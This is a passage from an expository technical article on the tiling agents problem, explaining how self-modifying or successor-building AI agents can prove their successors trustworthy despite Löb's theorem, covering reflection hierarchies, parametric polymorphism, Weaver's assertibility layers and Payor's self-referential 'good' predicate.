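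The same difficulty arises when M1 modifies itself and M2 is the rewritten version. Weaver points out that M1 could not vouch for its reasoning even before the change, so the rewriting does not cause the difficulty. An agent can even fail to approve staying switched on if its plan relies on decisions it will later make by the same rule.

### Three handovers

One repair is to give the child a weaker theory. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, and let T1 be T0 plus the reflection schema for T0. T2 adds the reflection schema for T1, and T3 adds the one for T2.

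Let M1 reason in T3 and design M2 to act on proofs in T2. Line 3 becomes "if T2 proves b → G, then b → G", which is an axiom of T3. (If there are infinitely many possible actions, M1 needs a version of the schema with a variable for the action.) M1 can now prove b₀ → G and switch M2 on. By the same argument, M2 can hand over to an agent that uses T1, which can hand over to one that uses T0.

The process stops after these three handovers. The agent with T0 has no axiom about proofs in T0, so it can't approve a copy of itself or rely on its own later decisions. Each generation can also prove less than the one before. For example, T3 proves that T2 is consistent, but T2 doesn't, so M1 may be able to approve a plan that M2 never could.

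Starting with T_1000 allows a thousand handovers. The union of all these theories, usually called T_ω, contains the reflection schema for every T_n but not for itself. An agent that reasons in T_ω therefore has to pick some particular n for its child, and however large n is, only n more handovers can follow.

### Chains with no last theory

Suppose the theories U0, U1, U2 and so on all contain Peano arithmetic, and each proves that the next can be trusted. This chain of handovers can't loop back to U0, because U0 would then prove its own consistency, but it could continue forever if there were no weakest theory.

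The logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computer could generate an infinite chain in which each theory proves the next one consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found the answer, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state in two parts:

- There is a computable sequence of sound theories, all extending Peano arithmetic, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent.
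- There is no computable sequence of consistent theories extending Peano arithmetic for which Peano arithmetic proves, as one general statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

So the theorem does not forbid infinite descent. It forbids chains that Peano arithmetic can recognise as descending all the way.

In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to prove the second part. In a simplified version of the proof, suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every theory in the chain contains Peano arithmetic and proves the next theory consistent. Let D be the statement that at least one theory in the chain is consistent, and reason in Peano arithmetic plus D. By D, some theory U_n in the chain is consistent. U_n proves that U_{n+1} is consistent, so U_n proves D. Since U_n also contains Peano arithmetic, Peano arithmetic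 plus D is consistent.

Peano arithmetic plus D proves its own consistency, so it must be inconsistent. Peano arithmetic therefore refutes D, which means every theory in the chain is inconsistent.

How much this limits an agent depends on its goal. Let G be the statement that the valves are never open together. If the child's theory is consistent, it proves b → G only if b → G is true, and Peano arithmetic can prove this fact about consistent theories. M1 therefore needs to prove only that M2's theory is consistent, and the first part of the theorem provides an endless chain of sound theories that make this possible. For goals of this kind, agents can keep handing over to successors forever without any of them relying on a false axiom.

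Other goals require more trust. If G is that a certain valve eventually shuts, M1 needs to know that M2's theory is Σ1-sound. Pakhomov and Walsh show that computable chains exist here too, at least for theories that extend a system weaker than Peano arithmetic. Each theory in their chain is Σ1-sound and proves that the next one is.

One level higher, this is no longer possible. A statement is Σ2 if it has the form "there is an x such that for every y, ...", followed by a condition a machine can check. For example, "from some step on, the valve stays shut" is Σ2. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that there is no computable sequence of Σ2-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Σ2-sound.

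| Example of a goal | What the parent proves about the child's theory | Endless computable chain of theories with this property? |
|---|---|---|
| The valves are never open together | Consistency | Yes |
| The valve eventually shuts | Σ1-soundness | Yes |
| From some step on, the valve stays shut | Σ2-soundness | No |

The negative result holds even if Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the chain is descending. The statement that the chain keeps descending is true and has the form "for every n, there is a proof". Since the first theory is Σ2-sound, it stays consistent when we add this statement as an axiom, and the argument can then proceed much as before.

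A parent that wants the whole reflection schema for its child's theory, so that it can trust the child on any goal, needs more than Σ2-soundness. If a computable chain of such parents and children never ends, none of their theories can be sound, because if one were, the chain from that theory onward would contradict the negative result.

Łełyk and Walsh construct endless chains at this level and above, but no program can compute them. In some of these chains, each theory proves that the next one is sound but cannot determine which theory that is. Such a proof is of little use to a parent that has to write its child's program.

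### Alexander's Knight–Darwin Law

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, reaches a similar limit by comparing what parents and children know. The Knight–Darwin Law is the biological principle that a line of organisms can't reproduce asexually forever, so it must either end or occasionally include an organism with more than one parent. Alexander argues that idealized artificial agents obey a similar law.

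His measure of an agent uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … with infinite numbers ω, ω + 1, and so on. Programs called notations can describe some ordinals. Roughly, an agent's measure is the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a notation for.

Suppose a parent knows its child's complete program and knows that the child is truthful, meaning that everything the child knows is true. The parent can write a program that lists everything the child will ever identify as a notation for an ordinal and combines these into a notation for an ordinal at least as large as all of them. Because the parent knows the child is truthful, it knows that the combined notation is genuine too. The parent's measure is therefore higher than the child's.

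Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so a line of agents that each create the next in this way must also end. If two agents write a child together, neither has to know the whole program, so the argument doesn't apply.

In an earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander treats a result of this kind as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, is inevitable. The argument seems to show less than that, because a child with a lower measure might still find proofs a million times faster than its parent. The parent might also create a child with a higher measure if it doesn't insist on knowing that the child is truthful. For example, an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can easily write a program that reasons in ZF. The result is better understood as a limit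 on which children a parent can trust. If the parent can vouch for everything the child will ever know, the parent's own knowledge already extends further than the child's.

Pakhomov and Walsh prove a theorem along these lines for theories about sets of numbers as well as numbers. Here a theory is sound if every statement it proves of the form "for every set X, ..." is true. No infinite chain of sound theories, computable or not, has each theory proving that the next is sound. Each sound theory can therefore be given an ordinal rank. For sufficiently strong theories, this rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength based on which orderings the theory can prove to have no infinite descent.

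### Counting down from a contradiction in set theory

Section 4 of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) presents two methods for continuing the handovers forever without letting the agents' strength fall below a chosen level. It claims that these methods show agents can avoid the obstacle, but that the methods only partly solve the underlying puzzle.

One of the two constructions resembles a chain of theories built by the logician Albert Visser and described by Łełyk and Walsh. U_n is Peano arithmetic plus the reflection schema for U_{n+1}, unless some number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, in which case U_n is just Peano arithmetic. The definition refers to itself, which Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences allows.

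If ZF is consistent, the exception never occurs. Each theory then has the reflection schema for the next, so a parent that uses U_n can prove that whatever a child proves in U_{n+1} is true. This gives line 3 for every action and goal.

The theories are also consistent. If ZF were inconsistent, the chain would stop at the first contradiction, and U0 would be Peano arithmetic with finitely many levels of reflection, like T3 but with more levels. ZF proves that all such theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then U0 is consistent". If U0 were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So U0 is consistent. Since U0 proves that U1 is consistent, and a consistent theory proves a consistency statement only if it is true, U1 is consistent too, and so on down the chain.

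The construction avoids the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay because Peano arithmetic can't prove that the chain continues, since it would have to prove that ZF is consistent. The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. If we add the axiom that ZF is consistent to each theory, the axiom implies that the chain never stops, and the argument with D then shows that all the enlarged theories are inconsistent. So each original theory refutes the axiom.

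These agents can therefore trust each other forever only because each wrongly believes that the chain will end. They expect it to end at the first contradiction in ZF, whose code number is larger than any number they can check.

This false belief does no harm if the goal is to keep the valves from being open together, because the theories are consistent, but it matters a great deal if the goal is to shut a valve eventually. An agent in the chain could hand the job to a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF and shuts the valve when it finds one. The agent can prove that the program will shut the valve, but the program will search forever and never shut it.

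Pakhomov and Walsh's chain of Σ1-sound theories uses a similar trick without this defect. Its axioms include the false statement that a stronger theory has a proof of a false Σ1 statement. If p is the code of that supposed proof, the theory in place n has p − n levels of reflection left. No false Σ1 statement follows from these axioms, so M could rely on such a theory to get a valve shut.

### Parametric polymorphism

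The other construction in the 2013 paper, parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same theory. The idea goes back to a sketch in the LessWrong post *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. The theory includes a constant K, which stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. Write T_K for this theory. For every statement φ(K), it has the axiom:

if T_K proves φ(K) and K > 0, then φ(K − 1).

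This is a slightly weaker version of the reflection schema. If a child has proved a statement about K, the parent may conclude the same statement about K − 1.

The goal has to mention K as well. Suppose that M1 acts at step 0, and only if it can prove that its action keeps the two valves from being open together at steps 0 to K. M2 acts at step 1, so it needs a proof covering steps 1 to K + 1. When M1 considers switching M2 on, it knows that M2 will act only on such a proof. By the axiom, M1 can replace K with K − 1 and conclude that the valves won't be open together at steps 1 to K. M1 can check step 0 directly, which completes the proof it needs for steps 0 to K. (If K = 0, checking step 0 is enough.) M2 can approve M3 in the same way, and so on.

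K drops by one to account for the step that has passed, so no agent needs a weaker theory than its parent. The theorem about descending chains doesn't apply, because T_K doesn't prove that T_K is consistent. When φ is 0 = 1, the axiom gives only "if K > 0, then T_K is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T_K therefore can't prove that K > 0.

The construction looks artificial because, as far as M1 can prove, K might be 0 and its guarantee might cover only the current step. An agent never discovers anything about K and can always approve another agent like itself, according to a reply in the comments on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post that extends the method. The reply addressed the concern that the agents would eventually run out, since every handover uses up one unit of K.

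The designers can justify much more than M1 can. If K is 0, the special axioms are trivially true, so every theorem of T_K is true for K = 0 as long as the other axioms are sound. If every theorem is true when K is some number n, then the special axioms are true when K is n + 1, and so every theorem is true for n + 1. By induction, the theorems of T_K are true whichever whole number K stands for. So if M1 has proved that the valves won't be open together for K steps, they will never be open together. M1 can't make this inference in T_K. If it could substitute 1 for K in its theorems, it could turn "if K > 0, then T_K is consistent" into a proof that T_K is consistent.

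Parametric polymorphism seems the best of these constructions, because its agents can rely on a theory without false theorems. However, it works best for goals that divide into steps. Suppose the goal is to shut a valve eventually, with no deadline. A child's proof of b → G lets the parent conclude b → G only on the condition that K > 0, which the parent can't prove. The designers could accept "if K > 0, then G" as the goal instead, but the parent of an agent with that goal can conclude only "if K > 1, then G", which restarts the countdown.

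### Weaver's layers of assertibility

Weaver's construction uses the assertibility operator Ass, and with an ordinary number of layers of Ass it would work much like the theories T3 to T0. If M2 may act once it has a proof that its action makes G assertible, then M1 can show that switching M2 on makes G assertible with two layers, Ass(Ass(G)). M1 can therefore approve M2 if M1 accepts one more layer than M2 does.

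To keep this going forever, Weaver adds constants κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on to the theory, with the axioms κ1 = κ2 + 1, κ2 = κ3 + 1 and so on. To take an action b, M1 must prove that if it takes b, then G holds with κ1 layers of Ass in front. M2 needs κ2 layers, M3 needs κ3, and so on. Below, T is the theory with these constants and Ass. M1 reasons as follows about switching M2 on.

1. M2 will take some action b, and only if T proves "if M2 takes b, then G is assertible with κ2 layers".
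2. Whatever T proves is assertible, by the single statement that T proves about its own theorems. So the sentence in quotation marks is assertible.
3. M2 takes b, so it is assertible that M2 takes b, by capture.
4. G is therefore assertible with one layer more than κ2, which is κ1 layers.

That is M1's licence. All the agents use the same theory, and M1 doesn't need line 3 of the original argument, because it concludes only that G has one more layer of assertibility, not that G is true. For the same reason, the theorem about descending chains doesn't apply.

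The constants are odd because ordinary numbers can't satisfy all of their axioms. If κ1 were 5, then κ6 would be 0 and κ7 would be −1. The axioms are still consistent, because any finite number of them can hold together if κ1 is large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number. He admits that the construction is "nonstandard", and says that the two constructions in the 2013 paper are similar in this respect. He thinks this is probably unavoidable without a fundamental change to the problem.

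A more serious difficulty is that the agents may never do anything except hand over. Suppose every agent has a slow but reliable method of achieving G, and uses it only if it can't find a licence for switching on a successor. Each agent can prove that its successor will act in one way or another, so each finds the licence and hands over. No agent ever uses the slow method, so G never happens. Fallenstein's story about thesis advisors had the same fault, except that everyone in it relied on someone earlier rather than someone later.

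In this case, M1 can prove that G is assertible with κ1 layers, although G is false. Weaver's Theorem 3.2 excludes this for any ordinary number of layers, and he assumes that a version of it still holds after he adds the constants. The version M1's designers would need, for κ1 layers, fails for agents like these. The agents with parametric polymorphism can't put off keeping the valves safe in this way, because each has to check its own step before relying on the next agent.

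### Whether the parent needs this much trust

M1 may not need a general proof about M2's reasoning. No program can decide for every program whether it ever opens both valves, but engineers can still prove that many particular control programs never do. Similarly, M1 might find a successor it can verify. It could also fit a lock that keeps the valves from opening together, and then prove the plant is safe whatever M2 does.

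These are good ways to delegate when they are available, and Löb's theorem doesn't affect them. M1 either knows what M2 will do or makes sure that M2's mistakes can't matter, so it doesn't have to rely on M2's judgement. The obstacle arises when M1 wants a successor because it will find plans that M1 hasn't thought of, and it blocks even the simplest such successor, an exact copy of M1.

M1 could instead check only that M2 has the same safeguards, approving any program that acts only on proofs in T and builds only successors with the same restriction. This rule can refer to itself, and an agent that follows it will approve its copies. But M1 would approve M2 because the two are alike, without having proved that doing so leads to G. An agent that reasons in a defective theory would approve copies with the same defect. The rule also doesn't help M1 evaluate a successor with a better proof system.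 To do that, M1 would need to know which differences are harmless, and the requirement to prove b → G was supposed to settle that.

Under Weaver's alternative, M2 only reports proofs, and M1 can act on the reports by the box rule. If M1 is modifying itself, the designers could let it rewrite the code that searches for proofs but not the code that acts on them. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, made a related proposal. The reader would accept a fixed "meta level" in a learning algorithm if the system built on top of it could still become very powerful, and thought the fixed level might make the system's good behaviour easier to prove.

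This may be enough for many purposes, since an agent could improve a great deal without replacing the part that decides when to act. But the designers would have to get that part right the first time. If M1 ever needs to replace it with another part that acts on its own proofs, M1 needs line 3 again.

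## Requiring each successor to arrive with its own proof

The constructions described so far change the theory that agents reason in so that an agent can approve its successor. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) keeps the theory T and changes what the parent has to prove about its successor.

### The chocolate problem

Payor's example comes from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a 2017 post by the LessWrong user cousin_it. Someone asks a program X one of two questions:

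- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a winner if it accepts chocolate, every program it accepts also accepts chocolate, every program those programs accept does too, and so on. Any other program is a loser. The chocolate stands for whatever the designers want every generation to preserve, such as keeping two valves from opening together. So that running time doesn't matter, cousin_it also gives X an oracle that answers at once whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence.

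It is easy to write a winner. The hard part is to write one that accepts a broad range of other winners, including itself. The post considers five programs, all of which say yes to chocolate. They differ in the successors they accept:

1. X accepts nobody.
2. X accepts Y if Y has the same source code as X.
3. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is a winner.
4. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".
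5. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps.

The first two programs win but are too strict. The second would reject a copy of itself with a renamed variable. The third rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

The fourth program, X, accepts itself, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is a tautology. But it also accepts every other program. For any program Y, let A be the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner." X accepts Y exactly when Peano arithmetic proves A. By definition, a winner accepts only winners, so Peano arithmetic proves that if X accepts Y, then A is true. This has the form □A → A, so by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic proves A. X therefore accepts every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate, so X is a loser.

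The fifth program avoids this by counting the steps to a loss. Losing in one step means refusing chocolate, losing in two steps means accepting a program that refuses it, and so on. If X accepts Y and X can't lose in n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in n steps, which is one step short of what the acceptance rule requires, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. X still accepts itself and every program that Peano arithmetic proves to be a winner.

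The fifth program wins if Peano arithmetic is sound. X says yes to chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. Then no program it accepts can lose in one step, so X can't lose in two steps. Then no program it accepts can lose in two steps either, and so on for any number of steps.

Wei Dai proposed another program, X, by email. X accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only successors that X would accept. cousin_it found a program that passes the fifth test but not this one. Dai's condition seems too narrow for an agent that wants a better successor, because a better successor might recognise good programs that X can't. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* had already raised a similar objection to an earlier proposal, under which a successor may not do anything that its parent wouldn't do.

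Both tests judge Y by comparing it with X. Payor instead looks for a standard that applies to any agent, whoever is judging it.

### Why the obvious agent rejects itself

A chain from X is a finite list of agents that starts with X and in which each agent accepts the next as its successor. Payor first calls X good if every agent in every such chain accepts the chocolate. Payor later gives "good" a second meaning, so we will write safe(X) for this first one.

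Safety is defined in terms of chains because the simpler definition, that X is safe if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only safe successors, is circular and doesn't always determine whether an agent is safe. Consider an agent N that accepts the chocolate and accepts only itself as a successor. On the simpler definition, N is safe if and only if N is safe, which is true whether or not N is safe. On the definition in terms of chains, N is safe, because every chain from N consists of copies of N, all of which accept the chocolate.

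T can prove the simpler version as a fact about chains:

safe(X) ↔ X accepts the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, safe(Y).

Now let P be an agent that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □safe(Y). This is cousin_it's third program with T in place of Peano arithmetic. T proves:

safe(P) ↔ for every Y, □safe(Y) → safe(Y).

The right-hand side asserts the reflection schema for statements of the form safe(Y). Let Y be an agent that refuses chocolate. T refutes safe(Y), so in T this instance of the schema is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, the statement that T is consistent. If T is consistent, it can't prove this, so it can't prove safe(P) either, and P rejects a copy of itself.

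P is still safe, as long as T is consistent and a machine can check each acceptance and refusal in a chain. If P accepted an unsafe agent Y, T could refute safe(Y) by tracing a chain from Y to an agent that refuses chocolate, just as it can trace the run of a bad control program.

### Proving that there will be a proof

Payor's second definition puts a box in front of the condition on successors:

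good(X) ↔ X accepts the chocolate and, for every Y that X accepts, □good(Y).

In words, X is good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good in the same sense. Let Q be an agent that accepts the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when □good(Y). Q accepts a copy of itself if T proves good(Q). By the definition, good(Q) amounts to two claims:

- Q accepts the chocolate.
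- For every Y, if □good(Y), then □good(Y).

The first holds because of how we built Q, and the second is true by its form alone. So T proves good(Q), and Q accepts Q.

P had to prove that whatever its successor proves will be true. Q only has to prove that its successor will accept no agent without a proof that the agent is good, which Q can see from the successor's program. The step from proof to truth comes later, once there is a particular successor Y and a proof of good(Y). The checked-proof principle then lets Q conclude good(Y). Q can therefore approve its own design while believing only what has been proved.

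Payor describes the general idea in terms of proof length. P looks for one proof, of some fixed length, that all later proofs of any length are trustworthy. Q looks for one proof that every new successor will have a proof, of whatever length, that it is good. He thinks P's search runs into Löb's theorem because the theorem's premise is a single finite proof, of □φ → φ, that covers infinitely many cases. If, for each length k, T had only a separate proof of length k + 1 that a proof of φ of length k implies φ, Löb's theorem would not follow. Payor says he has no clear explanation of why.

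The proof of Löb's theorem suggests a way to block it, which is to limit the length of proofs. The theorem's proof derives φ by first proving a self-referential sentence ψ, "if ψ is provable, then φ". With a length limit, ψ becomes "if ψ has a proof of length at most m, then φ", so deriving φ requires a proof of ψ of length at most m. But the proof of ψ includes a proof of the theorem's premise, that φ holds if it has a proof. The premise has to cover proofs of φ somewhat longer than m, and its own proof is longer than those. The proof of ψ is therefore longer than m, and the argument fails.

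### A definition that mentions itself

Since good(X) occurs in its own definition, we need to show that such a formula exists. The circular definition of safe(X) was a problem because the value of its right-hand side depended on that of safe(Y). In the new definition, "good" occurs only inside the box, where just the formula's code number matters. Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences therefore gives us such a formula, and T can prove that it satisfies the definition.

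By Löb's theorem, all solutions to Payor's equation are provably equivalent. A reader of Payor's post had objected that equations like this usually have infinitely many solutions, in which case an agent that used one solution as its predicate would trust its copies but not an agent that used another. The reader soon withdrew the objection because of this equivalence.

Suppose good and good′ both satisfy the definition, and let E be the statement that good(X) ↔ good′(X) for every X. We reason in T and assume □E.

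1. For every Y, it is provable that good(Y) ↔ good′(Y).
2. So □good(Y) ↔ □good′(Y), by D2.
3. The two definitions are the same except for these boxed statements, so good(X) ↔ good′(X) for every X. This is E.

T therefore proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. This means an agent that accepts Y when □good′(Y) holds is good, so Q accepts it. Two teams of designers could write different versions of the definition, and their agents would still accept each other.

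Adding the box changes the result for the agent N, which accepts only itself. The equation is now good(N) ↔ □good(N), so good(N) is a Henkin sentence, equivalent to its own provability, and T proves it by Löb's theorem. The circular definition left open whether N is good, but with the box the only possible answer is that it is, which is correct for N.

### Which successors Q accepts

An agent could also approve its copies just by recognising its own source code. Programmers call a program that can refer to its own source code a quine, and cousin_it's second program is the simplest agent of this kind. Payor asks whether his definition is the same trick in another form, and gives two reasons for thinking it does more.

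First, Q accepts every successor that P accepts. In symbols, T proves F, the statement that □safe(X) → □good(X) for every X. To prove F, we reason in T, assume □F, and suppose that T proves safe(X).

1. T proves that X accepts the chocolate, since this is part of safe(X).
2. If X accepts some Y, then T can verify that it does. Since T proves safe(X), it also proves safe(Y). T can prove that this step works for every Y.
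3. By □F, T proves that provably safe agents are provably good. So T proves that □good(Y) for every Y that X accepts.
4. Lines 1 and 3 together are a proof of good(X).

So T proves □F → F, and F follows by Löb's theorem. (Line 2 assumes that accepting a successor is a Σ1 statement. This holds for agents that accept when a search for a proof succeeds.)

Second, Q accepts P. Since P accepts Y only when □safe(Y), F implies that every successor of P is provably good. P's standard differs from Q's, and P can't even accept itself.

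Q can also accept a successor that searches for longer than it does. Suppose one version of Q looks only at proofs of up to a million symbols and is considering a version that looks at proofs of up to a trillion. The second version accepts Y only if it finds a proof of good(Y), and T can prove this from the program without carrying out the search. The proof only has to mention the number one trillion, so it can easily fit into a million symbols. This meets a requirement, stated in a comment on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, that a parent should reason about its offspring's actions and sensor readings only in general statements, because a parent that has to consider them case by case can only build an offspring much smaller than itself.

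However, Q rejects some successors that seem harmless. Payor's example is an agent R that accepts Y when it has a proof that a proof of good(Y) exists, or in other words when □□good(Y). R follows the release rule. For T to prove good(R), it would have to prove:

for every Y, □□good(Y) → □good(Y).

If Y refuses chocolate, T refutes good(Y), so this becomes □□(0 = 1) → □(0 = 1), which a Σ1-sound T can't prove. Q therefore rejects R. Yet the release rule adds no theorems to a Σ1-sound theory, so R accepts exactly the same successors as Q.

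The same calculation stops Q from approving a successor with one modest extra axiom. Let Q⁺ work like Q but reason in T plus the axiom that T is consistent. A proof of 0 = 1 in this larger theory amounts to a proof in T that T is inconsistent, which is □□(0 = 1). To approve Q⁺, Q would therefore need the implication that blocked R. So Q can hand over to an agent with more time, but not to one that has added even this axiom.

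Payor considers letting the agent use as many nested proofs as it wants, and expects that this would have difficulties of its own. Fast provability, which is provability with the release rule, illustrates one of them. Suppose we replace □ with □ᶠ in both the definition of good and the acceptance rule. The new agent approves itself for the same trivial reason as before. It also approves an agent that, like R, relies on a proof that a proof exists, since □□φ → □ᶠφ. But to approve a successor that accepts Y on a proof that a fast proof exists, the agent would need T to prove □□ᶠ(0 = 1) → □ᶠ(0 = 1), and by Löb's theorem a Σ1-sound T can't. The agent therefore accepts successors that rely on any fixed number of nested proofs, but rejects one that has proved only that some number is enough.

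Payor calls his solution brittle and specific to the problem. It works because he could put an extra box directly in front of the successor's proof search. He would like a better theory to supply such boxes automatically, by tracking proof lengths or levels of trust, and mentions parametric polymorphism as a source of ideas.

An objection that Yudkowsky made to quining agents also seems to apply here. In the comments on *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, he said that all the quining methods he and Herreshoff had considered treated "modify self" differently from other actions. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors would not give the copy this special treatment, because it would treat the building as an ordinary action. The chocolate problem has the same division, with one question for successors and another for everything else. In a chemical plant, designers who used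 Payor's definition would have to specify in advance which events count as accepting a successor. If M could create an agent in a way the definition didn't cover, good(M) would imply nothing about that agent.

### What T proves about a chain

The definition of good refers to the chocolate directly only for X itself. To see what it implies about later generations, suppose that T proves good(X₀), and that X₀ accepts X₁, X₁ accepts X₂ and X₂ accepts X₃. T can verify each acceptance. It then proves the following:

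- X₀ accepts the chocolate, and □good(X₁).
- □(X₁ accepts the chocolate), and □□good(X₂).
- □□(X₂ accepts the chocolate), and □□□good(X₃).
- □□□(X₃ accepts the chocolate).

T also proves this as a general statement about all chains of three handovers, which is the form a parent needs when it doesn't know who its successors will be. For the third successor, T proves only that it is provable that it is provable that it is provable that the successor accepts the chocolate. Each further generation adds another "it is provable that", and T has no general way to remove any of them.

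Giles, a LessWrong user, had proposed almost exactly this pattern in 2012, and Payor credits him with the idea. The setting was the game in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, where a player examines a series of programs. The player can double down, which raises the stakes and lets the program choose the next move. But a program that chooses to self-destruct loses everything. Giles called a program p quasi-safe if it meets an endless list of conditions:

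- p does not self-destruct after 0 steps.
- Peano arithmetic proves that p does not self-destruct after 1 step.
- Peano arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic proves that p does not self-destruct after 2 steps.
- The list continues in the same way, with one more layer of proof for each step.

He warned that he might have miscounted by one. He expected that a program that accepts provably quasi-safe programs would itself be quasi-safe. He also expected that people reasoning in a theory stronger than Peano arithmetic could show that quasi-safe programs never self-destruct. Payor's definition replaces the endless list with a single formula that refers to itself.

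Someone reasoning outside T has to remove the boxes, as Giles saw. Payor does this by assuming that T is sound, but Σ1-soundness is enough. If a Σ1-sound T proves □□□(X₃ accepts the chocolate), it also proves □□(X₃ accepts the chocolate), and repeating this step twice shows that T proves X₃ accepts the chocolate. A machine can check whether an agent accepts chocolate, so whatever a consistent T proves about it is true.

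Even if an agent reasons in a consistent theory, a later successor can still refuse chocolate. The defective theory PA⁺ proves □φ for every φ, so it proves that any agent that accepts chocolate is good, no matter which successors that agent accepts. If Q reasons in PA⁺, it will never accept an agent that refuses chocolate, because PA⁺ is consistent. But it will accept an agent that accepts chocolate and every possible successor, and that agent can then hand over to one that refuses chocolate.

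P has no such weakness. It is safe whenever its theory is consistent, even if that theory is PA⁺. Payor's change lets the agent approve copies of itself, but it requires the designers to assume Σ1-soundness, where P required only consistency. This hardly matters for designers who use Peano arithmetic, since few people who believe that it is consistent doubt that it is Σ1-sound. It would matter more for an agent that reasoned in a recently constructed theory.

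### A goal that can be postponed

A chain of agents fails the chocolate test at a particular generation, when one of them refuses, but other goals never fail at any particular moment. For example, if the agents have to press a button and it doesn't matter when, they can still press it later however long they wait.

Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, describes a failure like that of Weaver's agents when they only ever hand over. Agents A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on act one after another and reason in the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. Each theory proves that the next is sound. An agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it. A₀ can reason as follows:

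1. A₁ will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If A₁ leaves it alone, then T₁ proves that a later agent will press it.
3. T₁ is sound, so in that case a later agent will press it.
4. Either way, somebody after A₀ will press the button.

A₀ therefore leaves the button alone. Every later agent can reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

The note names a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong after this story. If each theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound, then all of the theories have only non-standard models. In the story, no agent with an ordinary number presses the button, but every theory proves that some numbered agent does. What the theories prove can be true only in a non-standard model, so none of them is sound, and each agent's trust in the next is misplaced.

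Payor's agents might seem to escape this, since Q never asserts that T is sound. His post doesn't test the method on a goal that can be postponed. The following derivation does so, and does not come from the published work. Define ev(X), for "eventually", by copying the pattern of good(X):

ev(X) ↔ X presses the button, or X hands over to some Y with □ev(Y).

As before, such a formula exists because ev occurs only inside the box, and it is unique up to provable equivalence. Now let Z be an agent that never presses the button and always hands over to itself. T can prove this about Z from its program. The first half of the definition is therefore false for Z, and the second half is just □ev(Z), so T proves:

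ev(Z) ↔ □ev(Z).

In particular, T proves □ev(Z) → ev(Z). By Löb's theorem, T proves ev(Z). An agent that hands over to any Y with □ev(Y) will therefore hand over to Z, and nobody will press the button.

Unlike the theories in the published paradox, T hasn't proved anything false here. ev(Z) is true, but it doesn't mean that anybody presses the button, and assuming that T is sound doesn't help. When designers remove a box from a statement about a good agent, they learn that the next agent accepts the chocolate. But removing the box from □ev(Z) leaves ev(Z), from which they learn only that □ev(Z) is true. However many times they unpack the definition, they never reach a statement that somebody presses the button.

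N is the agent that accepts the chocolate and accepts only itself. Without boxes, the definitions of both properties are circular for agents like N and Z. They imply only that N is good if N is good, and that Z eventually succeeds if Z eventually succeeds. N should count as good, because an endless chain in which nobody refuses the chocolate is a success, but Z should not count as eventually succeeding, because an endless chain in which nobody presses the button is a failure. Adding the box leaves only one possible answer, and by Löb's theorem that answer is always yes, which is right for N and wrong for Z.

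Payor's method therefore suits goals that a chain can violate only at some finite step, such as keeping two valves from opening together, but not goals that the agents must eventually achieve with no deadline, such as shutting a valve.

A deadline turns the second kind of goal into the first. Let ev(X, n) mean that X presses the button, or that n is greater than 0 and X hands over to some Y with □ev(Y, n − 1). Then ev(Z, 0) is false, ev(Z, 1) is equivalent to □(0 = 1), ev(Z, 2) to □□(0 = 1), and so on. A Σ1-sound T proves none of these, so an agent that uses this standard rejects Z however long the deadline is. But the designers have to choose a deadline, and the agent can't wait past it even if it could do better by waiting a little longer.

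The problem matters even though no real series of agents is infinite, because the reasoning can also mislead agents in a finite series. The first agent hands over to Z at once, and if the series later ends for a reason the agents didn't foresee, none of them will have pressed the button.

### Payor's lemma

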